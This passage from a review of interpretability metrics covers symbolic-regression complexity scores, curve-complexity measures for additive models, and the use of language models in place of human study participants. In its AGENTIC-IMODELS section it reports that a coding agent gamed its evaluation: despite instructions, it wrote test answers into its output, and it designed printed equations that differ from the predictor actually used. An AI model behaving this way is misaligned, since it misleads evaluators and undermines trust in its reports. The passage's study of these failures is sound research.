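When the team left out one group at a time and predicted its score, the equation had an R² of 0.55 and an average error of 26%. A gap of a few points between two formulas therefore means little. The equation also gives a square root and a cosine the same penalty and does not account for how awkward the numbers are. Respondents from university departments and a mathematics forum were probably more comfortable with formulas than most people.

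### Replacing formula size in symbolic regression

The team next used the equation to guide symbolic regression. The program searched for formulas with a good trade-off between error and either the learned score or formula size. The team ran each version 50 times on 13 datasets and compared formulas at the same relative position on the two frontiers.

Among the most accurate formulas, those found using the learned score had significantly lower training error than those from the size-based search on 12 datasets, and significantly lower test error on 9. They were often longer but typically had fewer non-arithmetic operations.

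However, formulas at the same position on two frontiers can differ in complexity. On the Airfoil dataset, the search using the learned score produced formulas with a median size of 13 and a test error of 0.519, as a share of the outcome's variance. The size-based search produced formulas with a median size of 5 and an error of 0.586. The longer formulas were also worse by the learned score, losing 5.5 points against 2.3 for the shorter ones. Further along the learned-score frontier, where the median size was also 5, the error was also 0.586. On this dataset, at least, the more accurate formulas were more complex by both measures.

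The researchers judged the new formulas "arguably more interpretable" after inspecting them, but did not test them on people. The search could also use logarithms and exponentials, so the researchers were using the equation to score operations that no survey respondent had seen.

### Personalized scores and later work

Virgolin and colleagues later learned a separate score for each user. They recruited 61 engineering students and used two datasets, on Boston house values and credit approval. While the program searched for formulas, it repeatedly showed the student two of them and asked which was more interpretable. A neural network learned from these choices and guided the rest of the search, which took about ten minutes.

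Afterwards, students compared formulas from their own session with similarly accurate ones from searches that used the 2020 equation or formula size, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas. Among the more complex housing formulas, they preferred the personalized ones by almost 15 percentage points over those found with the equation and by 20 over those found with size. For credit approval, they preferred the personalized formulas by 10 points over those found with the equation, but preferred those found with size over the personalized ones by about 7.

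The study also provides some evidence that the 2020 equation is closer to people's judgments than size is. Virgolin and colleagues ranked about 9,000 formulas by each student's learned score and measured how much the rankings disagreed, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for a random order. The students' rankings differed by 0.13 from one another, 0.20 from the equation's and 0.25 from the ranking by size. But each student's network had first trained on 100 formulas scored by the equation, which built in some agreement with it. The screen also displayed each formula's size, which may have influenced the students' choices. And the students only compared the formulas and did not have to use them.

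Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (*An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*) found the opposite in a 2024 retest with 42 students. The students tended to prefer formulas from searches that used the equation or size over personalized ones. However, they made only about 50 choices per session, compared with about 100 in the original study, and the new network used a more general description of each formula, which takes more data to learn from. In the paper's simulations with artificial users, such networks usually ranked formulas poorly with fewer than 50 choices. Personalization may still work with users willing to make more choices, but the two studies together do not show a reliable benefit.

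Researchers still measure interpretability by size alone. *GENSR* (2026), a symbolic regression paper, counts the tokens in the final equation. *GESR* (2026) counts the nodes in the tree that represents the formula, and compares methods only on problems where all of them reached an R² above 0.999. This avoids the Airfoil problem, because no method can gain accuracy by producing longer formulas. But a node count would still rate the two seven-token formulas above as equally interpretable.

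### Time, errors and the size at which people failed

| Count | Slower answers? | More errors? | Largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, trees | Yes | Yes | Not stated; one example path has 32 |
| Operations, logistic regressions and neural networks | Yes | No clear trend | More than 100 |
| Lines in a rule set | Yes | In one of four experiments | 10 |
| New concepts | Yes | No | 5 |
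| Repeated conditions | Slightly | No clear effect | 5 |
| Learned equation for formulas | Not part of the score | Predicts accuracy and confidence combined | Four variables |

These counts track response time best, though it is better to count new concepts separately from lines when predicting it. Errors are harder to predict. For formulas, the learned equation comes closest to predicting them, and most of its penalties come from non-arithmetic operations and nesting. A lower score can reflect wrong answers, lower confidence or both, and the equation doesn't separate the two.

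None of the studies establishes a size beyond which people can no longer cope with a model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond 100 operations, but only their neural networks were that large, so the cause could be the type of model rather than its size. The rule sets may have been too short to reach a limit. The survey equation is linear, so it gives the twentieth operation the same weight as the second and could not show a limit even if one existed.

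The New York experiments suggest that the limit can be far below 100 operations. The eight-feature price formula takes 16, and people who could see it predicted its output less accurately than people who could not. Those who saw the formula had no worksheet and did not have to calculate the answer. Slack and colleagues' participants had each multiplication laid out for them, so their results show how much arithmetic people can do with step-by-step help, and a reader who has only the formula may give up much sooner.

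## Tests of curve complexity in additive models

Readers of an additive model can skip most of the arithmetic because they can look up each feature's contribution on a curve. Curves can also be hard to read, and researchers have tried to measure this difficulty by counting how often a curve changes direction. In the main experiment, people read and remembered the simpler displays better, but they gave the worst answers about how the output would change when they used the simplest display.

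### Reading values off a curve

Suppose a model of apartment prices starts from an average of $300,000 and adds the values of two curves. The floor-area curve is at +$10,000 for 60 square metres, and the station curve is at +$15,000 for a five-minute walk, so the prediction is $325,000. For a fifteen-minute walk, the station curve is at −$5,000. A reader only has to subtract one station-curve value from the other to see that going from five minutes to fifteen lowers the prediction by $20,000, whatever the floor area.

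The height of a single curve is partly arbitrary. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction the same. Centring each curve on zero solves this, but not the ambiguity caused by correlated features. In one simulation, they replaced a feature that affected the outcome with a closely related one. The test error barely changed (0.528 against 0.539), but the second model attributed the effect to a different feature. Two people could therefore each learn to predict one of these models perfectly and still come away with different accounts of the data.

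### Degrees of freedom and changes of direction

Software for additive models reports degrees of freedom for each curve, which readers may take as a count of its bends. In *MGCV* (2013), a mailing-list exchange about an R package for fitting these models, a user asks whether one, two and three degrees of freedom mean a roughly straight, quadratic and cubic effect, and the reply is that they do, approximately.

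A curve's degrees of freedom do not determine how often it changes direction. A cubic may change direction twice or, like x³, not at all. A curve of price against floor area that rises steeply up to 80 square metres and then levels off might use four degrees of freedom without ever turning down. Conversely, if an analyst fixes a wave's position and wavelength in advance and estimates only its height, the curve has one degree of freedom however many times it rises and falls.

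The degrees of freedom of a penalized curve also depend on the formula used. If a curve has ten coefficients and the penalty shrinks each to 40% of its unpenalized size, the usual formula on R Documentation's *edf* page gives four degrees of freedom. An alternative formula on the same page gives 6.4, even though the reader sees the same curve.

### Visual chunks

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, count the visual chunks a reader sees in a curve, dividing it at its peaks and troughs. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks, while one that climbs and then levels off has one. The idea goes back to a psychology experiment by Carswell, Emery and Lonon (1993), *Stimulus complexity and information integration in the spontaneous interpretations of line graphs*. Abdul and colleagues report that people in that experiment took longer to understand graphs with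 more changes of trend, especially when the trend reversed.

A display can also include features with straight-line effects. Abdul and colleagues draw these either as line graphs or as "lollipops", which are dots on sticks whose position shows the coefficient. The cognitive load of the whole display is proportional to a weighted sum:

load = chunks in curved graphs + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

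Each chunk in a curved graph counts as 1, each straight-line graph as α, and each lollipop as β. A display with one three-chunk curve, one straight-line graph and four lollipops has a load of 3 + α + 4β. Features not shown in the display add nothing to the load.

COGAM (Cognitive-GAM) produces hybrids of a sparse linear model and a full additive model. It first drops the features that carry the least information about the outcome. It then fits straight lines to the remaining features that relate most linearly to the outcome and smooth curves to the others. It produces many candidate models by varying how many features it drops and how many it fits with straight lines. The fitting penalty applies to curvature rather than chunks, so the chunk count matters only when someone chooses among the finished models.

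### Calibrating the load against reading time

To estimate α and β, Abdul and colleagues had 305 people each study one of 27 versions of a display. The versions had 4, 8 or 12 features, and the share of features with curves ranged from none to all. The researchers told participants to memorize the display because it would disappear before the questions, and recorded how long each person studied it.

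The regression explained 34% of the variance in log reading time, including any variance explained by the participants' age and recall accuracy. The percentages in the table were calculated assuming natural logarithms.

| One more of these, with the others held fixed | Weight | Change in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Curved graph | 0.385 | +47% |
| Chunk in a curved graph | −0.073 | −7% |
| Straight-line graph | 0.071 | +7% |
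| Lollipop | 0.049 | +5% |

The negative weight for chunks fits the theory poorly. Among displays with the same number of curves, people spent less time on those with more chunks. However, nearly all the displays had about 3.4 chunks per curve, so the data could barely separate the effect of chunks from that of curves.

Abdul and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the number of curves with 0.293 times the number of chunks. This combines the two weights into a single weight of about 0.04 per chunk (0.385 × 0.293 − 0.073), which they report as 0.039. The combined weight is positive only because displays with more chunks also had more curves. The calibration is therefore evidence that more curves slow people down, but not that more bends in the same curve do.

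The published values are α = 1.83 and β = 0.686. Dividing the straight-line weight by the chunk weight gives 0.071 ÷ 0.039 = 1.82, which agrees with α. The same calculation for lollipops, using the slightly different lollipop weight in the combined equation, gives 0.048 ÷ 0.039 = 1.23, which does not agree with β. Dividing the lollipop weight by the straight-line weight does agree, giving 0.049 ÷ 0.071 = 0.69, so β appears to compare a lollipop with a straight-line graph rather than with a chunk.

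Abdul and colleagues' conclusion that lollipops are quicker to take in than straight-line graphs holds either way, but the slip matters to anyone who uses the weighted sum. With β at 1.23, a typical curve of 3.4 chunks costs as much as 2.8 lollipops, so replacing three lollipops with one curve would slightly reduce the load. With β at 0.686, the curve would have to replace five. (The frontiers that Abdul and colleagues plotted in units of reading time may have come directly from the regression, in which case the error would not affect them.)

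### The frontier on four datasets

Abdul and colleagues plotted load against accuracy for models of Boston house prices, Ames house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They measured accuracy by R² on held-out data and excluded categorical features. More accurate models generally had more chunks, but the shape of the frontier varied.

For Boston, some hybrids were about as accurate as the full additive model and had about the same load as the sparse linear model. On another dataset, every reduction in load also reduced accuracy. For Ames, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full additive model, probably because many of the relationships are close to linear. Some hybrids matched the sparse linear model's accuracy with a lower load, because a few curves replaced a larger number of linear terms.

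The ideal hybrid would be at least as accurate as the full additive model and impose no more cognitive load than the sparse linear one. Abdul and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not exist for a given dataset, and suggest choosing one that comes close to meeting both conditions.

### Faster reading and worse answers about changes

The main experiment compared a sparse linear model drawn as lollipop plots, a full additive model drawn as line graphs, and a hybrid of the two. All three predicted Boston house prices and had 12 features available. Abdul and colleagues chose a hybrid that was nearly as accurate as the full model and had nearly as low a cognitive load as the linear one, so the test conditions favoured their method.

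Each participant memorized one display, then drew its curves and set its coefficients from memory. Participants then took a recognition test, matching feature names to unlabelled charts. With the display back on the screen, they answered counterfactual questions about how much the output would change if one feature went from one value to another. To limit fatigue, participants answered questions about only four features.

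| Outcome | Sparse linear | Hybrid | Full additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Shorter | Shorter | Longest |
| Recall of curves and coefficients | Better | Better | Worst |
| Error on counterfactual questions | Largest | Middle | Smallest |

The sparse linear model and the hybrid did not differ significantly in reading time or recall. Recognition scores (about 3.2 out of 4) and people's ratings of their own mental effort were similar for all three displays.

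The order reversed for counterfactual questions, probably because participants with a line graph could compare two heights, while those with a lollipop chart had to read off a coefficient and multiply it by the change in the feature. One participant complained of having to do much of the maths, and another found negative coefficients confusing. Memory also mattered much less than in the recall task, since everyone could see the display again.

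The type of chart changed along with the type of model, so this result does not show that a curved effect is easier to use than a linear one. The study did not test a sparse linear model drawn entirely as straight-line graphs. If readers had answered as well with that model as with the full additive model, the worse answers would have been due to the lollipop charts. The correct answer to the same question also differed between models, and Abdul and colleagues scored each guess by its relative difference from the model's answer. On that scale, a small mistake counts heavily when the correct change is close to zero.

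Abdul and colleagues conclude that lower cognitive load helps people form more accurate mental models. The recall scores support this conclusion, but the counterfactual scores are evidence against it.

The paper contradicts itself on which display people found easiest to understand. In its test, the sparse linear model and the hybrid scored higher than the full additive model. But the same paragraph describes the linear model as surprisingly hard to understand compared with the additive one, and the summary describes the linear model as the least easy. The reported results can't support a conclusion in either direction until someone checks the original ratings.

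Only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried the main survey passed a chart-reading test, and 305 of 1,318 passed in the calibration study. People took the test before seeing the display, so it should not have biased the comparison between groups, but the results describe roughly the best fifth of an online sample at reading charts. The paper's group sizes of 130, 131 and 120 add up to 381, leaving 17 of the 398 people unaccounted for.

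### Rebuilding a model from people's drawings

Abdul and colleagues scored recall of both drawn curves and remembered coefficients by turning each participant's memories into a model. They fitted a smooth line through each drawing, added a linear term for each remembered coefficient, and ran the resulting model on held-out houses. The score is the R² between this model's predictions and the real model's, using only the features in the test.

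Suppose the tested features contribute $0, $100,000 and $200,000 to the real model's predictions for three houses, and a participant's reconstructed model gives $20,000, $100,000 and $160,000. In thousands of dollars, her score is

1 − (20² + 0² + 40²) ÷ (100² + 0² + 100²) = 0.90

Errors count only where there are test houses, so forgetting a sharp peak at the far end of a curve would barely lower her score if few houses fall there. If she drew every shape perfectly but $60,000 too high, her score would drop to 0.46, even though she could still use the curves to answer every question about a change correctly.

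Abdul and colleagues also define a version that compares the reconstructed model with actual prices instead of the original model's predictions. This version measures how well the reconstructed model predicts prices, so a participant who correctly remembers an inaccurate model could score badly.

Participants had only one session to learn their display. *Incremental XAI* (2024) suggests that COGAM could introduce curviness in steps, so that people learn a simple version before the details. The paper's experiment taught people sparse linear models in stages and did not test curves.

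### Kinks and perceived effort

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied single curves instead of whole displays. They fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets, which produced 1,120 plots, and chose 144 with a wide range of shapes. They standardized the axes and removed the labels so that participants did not know what the curves described.

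After 26 of 83 recruits failed a chart-reading test, 57 participants remained. Each rated how much mental effort 32 plots took on a nine-point scale, which gave every plot at least 12 ratings. Participants also ranked plots by effort and, for each of eight pairs, picked the plot that took more effort.

The team began with 25 possible metrics and kept five: graph length (the distance along the curve), polynomial degree (the lowest degree that approximates the curve closely), the number of visual chunks, the number of kinks and the average distance between kinks. A kink means a peak or a trough, not a sharp corner, so the term max(0, x₃ − 1) from the earlier example formula has a corner but no kinks. A staircase that only goes up has no kinks either.

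| Metric | R² for average effort | R² after taking logarithms | Average correlation with rankings | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinks | 0.732 | 0.864 | 0.755 | 75.4% |
| Visual chunks | 0.691 | 0.857 | 0.677 | 70.6% |
| Polynomial degree | 0.575 | 0.735 | 0.717 | 73.9% |
| Average kink distance | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.608 | 71.3% |
| Graph length | 0.612 | 0.694 | 0.688 | 78.3% |
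| Average human rating | – | – | 0.760 | 80.3% |

The best-fitting equation is

perceived effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

It predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.4 for one with 6 and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, each additional kink adds less effort than the one before. The second kink adds 0.56 points and the twelfth adds 0.11.

The number of kinks predicted people's rankings almost as well as the average human rating did. Predictions based on kinks didn't match the participant's ranking in 15.6% of pairs, and another 9.0% were tied because both curves had the same number of kinks. Breaking these ties at random would give about 80% agreement, close to the figure for the human ratings.

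Kruschel and colleagues' claim that the result challenges earlier research's focus on visual chunks seems too strong. A curve should have one more chunk than it has kinks, so the two counts should put any set of curves in the same order. The two counts correlate differently with people's rankings, which suggests that the software detected trend reversals and peaks by different rules. After the logarithmic transformation, the two counts also explain nearly the same share of the variance.

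The 86.4% figure is probably higher than an analyst would see in practice. The team narrowed down the metrics partly by their correlation with perceived complexity, and took logarithms after noticing a pattern in the errors. The rankings and pairs used the same 144 plots as the ratings, so the team did not test the equation on new curves. The figure also describes average ratings, which are easier to predict than one person's.

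Above all, Kruschel and colleagues' ratings describe how much effort people thought a curve took, not whether they could predict anything from it. Participants did read values off the graphs before rating them, and a preliminary analysis found that more people made mistakes on plots with higher predicted effort. The paper calls this correlation strong but gives the details only in a supplement. In Abdul and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, effort ratings did not differ between displays, even though reading time and recall did. Each participant in that experiment saw only one display and had nothing to compare it with, while Kruschel and colleagues' participants saw dozens of plots.

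The equation also applies to only one unlabelled plot at a time. An analyst could use it to choose between a smooth and a jagged version of the same curve, but there is no tested way to combine the scores of 12 curves into a single score for the whole model.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Kruschel and others from the same group worked on a follow-up study of whole models, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025). The team fitted 92 additive models of bike rentals, all with an R² of at least 0.83. The models differed in which features they left out, how many interactions they included, how finely their curves could vary, and whether some curves had to be monotonic.

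The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful several of these models were. A program then used the ratings to pick a suitable model for each of 53 people, while the other 55 received one at random. Everyone wrote five business insights based on their model. The insights averaged 1.82 out of 6 in the personalized group and 1.88 in the random group, and perceived effort did not differ significantly either.

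The program chose 44 different models for the 53 people, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence of distinct individual needs. But 53 random draws from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones, so the variety alone is weak evidence. The researchers also found that individuals rated some settings consistently, which is more relevant.

The experiment compared personalized models with random ones, not simple curves with jagged ones, so it does not show that curve complexity is harmless. The task was also easy. Most participants just described what the plots showed, such as rentals peaking in the morning and evening, and a jagged curve may show that as clearly as a smooth one.

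### Drawing interactions as curves

Additive models often need interactions between features to predict well, and pairwise interactions are usually shown as heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes instead drawing several curves for a feature, each of which applies under a simple condition. In its model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

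The typical error on new data was 100 rentals for the plain additive model, 62 for the version with conditional curves and 55 for the one with heatmaps. With conditional curves, changing one feature can also switch another feature to a different curve. A dotted line marks each place where this happens, and a reader who crosses it can no longer read the exact change in the prediction from the curve she is following.

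In the paper's study, 25 people answered questions about how the bike-rental prediction changes with the hour. They were right 54% of the time with conditional curves and 34% with heatmaps, but these averages cover only two questions. When asked how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, 10 people were right with the curves and 3 with the heatmaps. The gap was much smaller on the other question, where 17 people were right with the curves and 14 with the heatmaps.

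Everyone used the curves first, after instructions and a warm-up on a simpler model, but had no similar warm-up for the heatmaps. That preparation may explain some of the difference, although practice with the curves could also have helped people with the heatmaps. The experiment did not vary the number of curves, so it did not test the paper's judgment that two curves for a feature are readable at a glance and eight are not.

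## Using language models in place of human participants

The four New York experiments needed 3,800 people to compare two linear formulas. Language models can answer questions about hundreds of regression models at much lower cost, so some researchers now use them in place of people. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked language models roughly 38,000 questions about fitted regression models and used the answers to guide an automatic search for new regression methods. The search found accurate methods whose printed output a language model could use. But some of these methods printed answers to the test questions, and others printed one equation and predicted with another.

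### Scoring the printed text of a model

The test has four steps:

1. Generate data from a known function.
2. Fit the regression model and print it as text, such as an equation, a tree or a table.
3. Give a language model this text and one question, and nothing else.
4. Mark the answer right or wrong, allowing a small numerical error.

In one example, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. Ridge regression fitted to these data prints

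y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

The question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are zero. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. The true function gives 6, and that answer is probably close enough to count as correct too.

The score is the share of correct answers. There are 200 tests of six types:

| Type | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which feature matters most? |
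| Point simulation | 43 | What is the output for this input? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much does the output change if x₀ rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | What value of x₀ would give this output? |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Does a prediction take ten operations or fewer? |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What is the output when the data contain thresholds, curves or interactions? |

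Singh and colleagues used 43 tests during the search and held out the other 157. They describe the split as random, but the two sets have very different mixes of test types. The held-out set has 26 or 27 tests of each type, while the development set has 17 on point simulation and two on counterfactual reasoning. A method's score could therefore differ between the two sets even if nobody had tailored the method to the development tests.

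Some questions were much harder than others. Across all the methods, the language model named the most important feature 97% of the time in one development test, but found the input that would produce a target output only 25% of the time in another. Tests with more features were not always harder. On the held-out tests, it was right 29% of the time for linear data with two to four features and 90% of the time with seven to nine active features. Each of these figures covers only three tests, so the particular inputs and tolerances may matter more than the number of features.

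The paper's example of a counterfactual question is also inconsistent. It gives an output of 8.50 when x₀ is 2.18 and the other features are zero, but the printed equation gives 6.51. This may be a slip in the illustration, but if the actual test had the same mismatch, the language model could have been marked wrong despite doing the algebra correctly.

### Accuracy and interpretability scores

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, carried out the search. It edited a regression method, received the method's accuracy and its score on the development tests, and tried again. Singh and colleagues ran the search nine times and compared the 467 resulting methods with 16 existing ones, including least squares, the lasso, trees, additive models and random forests.

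They measured accuracy on 65 real and artificial datasets, using at most 1,000 cases from each. On each dataset, they ranked all 483 methods by root mean squared error. They averaged each method's ranks and divided by 483, so lower is better. TabPFN, a large network already trained on many other tables, had the best accuracy rank of the existing methods.

| Method | Accuracy rank | Score on held-out tests |
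|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Least squares | Between 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.69 |
| HingeEBM, from the search | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, from the search | 0.36 | 0.80 |

HingeEBM was nearly as accurate as TabPFN by this measure and scored about as well as least squares on the questions. It led least squares by only 0.02, or about three of the 157 questions, so its improvement over least squares is in accuracy. The ranks don't show how much the errors differed, and some datasets count more than once. For example, cpu_act appears three times.

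The two scores also come from different fitted models. The accuracy rank is based on models fitted to the 65 datasets, with up to 50 features each, while the questions are about models fitted to separate synthetic data, often with only a few features. A score of 0.71 therefore applies to the fitting procedure and the way it prints models, and does not show that a language model could answer 71% of questions about the text HingeEBM prints for a real dataset.

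Singh and colleagues wanted methods that AI agents could read, and they have some evidence that they succeeded. They gave four data-analysis agents access to ten of the new methods and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the agents' reports against expert analyses. Average ratings rose by 8% to 73%, and the strongest agent improved the least. Telling the agents to use existing interpretable packages instead made little difference.

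### Changing the language model

GPT-4o also answered the questions in most of the experiments. Singh and colleagues repeated the tests on 41 methods with other language models. The correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The methods ranged from short equations to black boxes, and a high correlation is easier to reach across that range than among several short equations.

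Scores were lower overall with GPT-5.4, and TabPFN's fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right. TabPFN's 0.17 may therefore be largely due to lucky guesses.

HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50 with GPT-5.4. In a separate run with GPT-5.4, least squares scored 0.69 on the held-out tests. The paper is inconsistent about which tests produced the 0.50, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. Still, HingeEBM's small lead over least squares could easily depend on the choice of language model.

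A more capable language model could also make the score less informative. If it had a calculator or could run code, it could work out predictions from any complete printout, even a tree with 1,000 questions. The tree would then score as well as a three-term formula, although a person would find it much harder to use.

### Methods that printed the test answers

The researchers told the coding agent not to write the test answers into the text, but some of its methods did include them, especially those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at its highest reasoning setting. These methods scored well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected them by hand and found answers to specific development questions in the printed text.

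The development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65 after the researchers removed the methods with suspiciously large drops. Because of that removal, the correlation overstates how well a development score predicts a held-out one.

New questions can expose memorized answers, but they may not expose text that describes a different model from the one making the predictions.

### Printed equations that differ from the predictor

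HingeEBM predicts in two stages. It fits a lasso to straight-line pieces of each feature, then usually adds an explainable boosting machine to capture what the lasso missed. The printed text leaves out the second stage and reduces the first to one slope per feature. Its heading, "Ridge Regression", is wrong for both stages.

The paper gives an example in which the true function is 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a bent line in x₂. The bent line has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. HingeEBM prints

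y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

With the other features at zero, the printed equation works well on one side of the bend and badly on the other:

| x₂ | Printed equation | True function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| −2 | −3.19 | −0.60 |

According to Singh and colleagues, the hidden second stage captures the bend. If so, the model's prediction at −2 should be much closer to −0.60 than to −3.19, and a reader who did the printed sum correctly would badly mispredict the model's output.

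The researchers marked some answers against the fitted model's predictions and others against the function that generated the data. An answer that matches the model's predictions shows that the text describes the predictor accurately for that question. Matching the generating function shows only that the text describes the data, so a good short equation would pass this second test even if the program used a completely different function to predict.

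Simple synthetic data may hide the problem. HingeEBM adds its second stage only when the first leaves enough variation unexplained, so on purely linear data the printed equation may be almost the whole model. The hidden stage is likely to matter more on the 65 datasets used for the accuracy rank, which probably include more complicated patterns.

As with HingeEBM, the agent designed the printed text separately from the predictor in eight of the ten methods that the paper highlights. Some of these texts simplify the predictor only mildly. SmartAdditive, for example, prints a single slope in place of a feature's curve only if a straight line explains more than 90% of the curve's variance, and otherwise prints a table of values. HybridGAM simplifies more, because its text leaves out a random forest that adjusts every prediction.

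### Predicting the output without the explanation

A language model can also give the right answer without using the text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, examined this problem in text classifiers. It repeated and extended the method of *ConSim* (2025), in which a language model sees explanations of a classifier and then predicts its output for new texts.

The researchers used four fairly small language models and six datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. In each round, a language model saw up to 20 examples of the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on the other half. They repeated this with 50 different selections.

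Even without examples or explanations, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Someone who always gave the true category would score about 0.5, so the language models must also have matched many of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations in terms of concepts, such as "dentistry" for a dentist's biography, typically raised the scores of three of the four language models by one to three percentage points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with explanations.

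The language models' answers often stayed the same when the examples and explanations changed, with predictions agreeing 77% to 90% of the time across different combinations. The problem was clearest with IMDB film reviews. With no examples, the language models matched the reviews' true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, because they were predicting the reviews' sentiment instead of the classifier's output. Explicit instructions to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

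*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. In its test, an explanation that only named the category, for example by linking Class 0 to "surgeon", beat the best real concept method by about two points, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

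The study's recommendations are to:

- include more cases that the classifier gets wrong
- add a baseline that only reveals the labels
- use several language models and report each one separately
- repeat the test enough times to give stable estimates, and report the size of each effect
- choose new or difficult tasks that the language model can't already solve.

These results do not prove that the language models ignored the explanations, and larger models that reason before answering might behave differently. The same risk exists in regression, where a language model asked to predict an apartment-price model's output could give a reasonable answer from what it already knows about apartments. Singh and colleagues avoid most of this risk by calling their features x₀, x₁ and so on, but their test then can't show whether meaningful feature names help a reader.

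### Comparisons with human participants

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used language models to compare types of explanation, leaves open how closely such results match human thinking. Some studies have compared language models with people directly, but those described below used yes-or-no predictions and other tasks, not regression models.

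*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study with seven language models. Participants in the original study learned how an AI system used a few facts about each case to judge whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. They rated explanations, predicted the system's decisions and said how confident they were.

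The two best language models matched six of the original study's nine statistical conclusions. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all the conclusions about prediction, though its accuracy differed from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals. Language models were worst at reproducing people's confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that the original study may have been in the language models' training data.

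*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) made the broadest comparison, adapting five human studies for 14 language models and comparing how people and the models ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order.

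In the study closest to simulatability, people learned to predict blood-alcohol results. Their accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Eight of the 14 language models put the three conditions in the same order, whereas random ordering would produce two or three matches on average. However, the language models worked with a different, synthetic dataset, and models trained on similar text may share tendencies, so they can't be treated as 14 independent tests.

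Kenny and colleagues also explain when a language model will rank the conditions in the right order despite performing much better or worse than people. It is certain to do so if the difference between its score and people's score changes less from one condition to another than people's own score does.

The New York formulas show how this substitution could fail. People's simulation error was $261,000 when they could see the eight-feature formula and $239,000 when they could not. Suppose a language model did the arithmetic perfectly with the visible formula and guessed as badly as people did with the hidden one. Its error would be close to zero with the visible formula and $239,000 with the hidden one. Because the language model is better at arithmetic than people are, its results would make the visible formula look much easier to simulate, even though people did slightly worse with it.

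A language model that realistically substitutes for people would also have to reproduce their shortcuts, such as ignoring explanations. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict the outputs of classifiers that used five features. Some participants saw scores for how important each feature was to a prediction. In 22% to 35% of the test sessions with these scores on screen, depending on the dataset, participants' answers best fitted a strategy that ignored the scores.

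Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a program that imitates people's strategies and limited memory. It fitted participants' individual answers more closely than a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method or a small neural network. Its advantage was less consistent on a measure that includes a penalty for the number of adjustable settings. The neural network did better on that measure when participants saw both the size and direction of each feature's effect (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The researchers did not compare the program with a language model, and they recommend using it to suggest hypotheses for studies with people.

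### Controls for a language-model study

A test of a regression method that uses a language model needs a condition in which the regression model isn't shown, just as a study with people does. The questions should use the same feature names in both conditions, because names such as "floor area" can give away part of the answer.

The researcher should write the final questions separately and keep them from the person or agent designing the method. Singh and colleagues suggest that even the development tests could run behind an interface that hides the questions and expected answers from the agent. The development and final questions should have the same mix of types, so that a drop in score is easier to interpret.

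The researcher can check that the text matches the predictor by turning the printed equation back into a program and comparing its outputs with the real model's on held-out data. R² is useful for this comparison, but it can hide large errors. In the HingeEBM example, suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the real model has learned the true function exactly. The R² between the printed equation and the model is then about 0.83, even though the equation is off by 2.59 when x₂ is −2. The report should also include the largest disagreements and where they occur. Questions about the model's output should be graded against the model's own predictions.

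Finally, some people should answer the same questions about the same printed models. Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to narrow down the options, then optionally testing the shortlist in a pilot with people. For regression, people should also see models that scored poorly with the language model, since testing only the shortlist would miss any good options left out of it. They should see both long and short formulas, because people and language models are likely to differ most in arithmetic.

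## Deciding whether a metric tracks understanding

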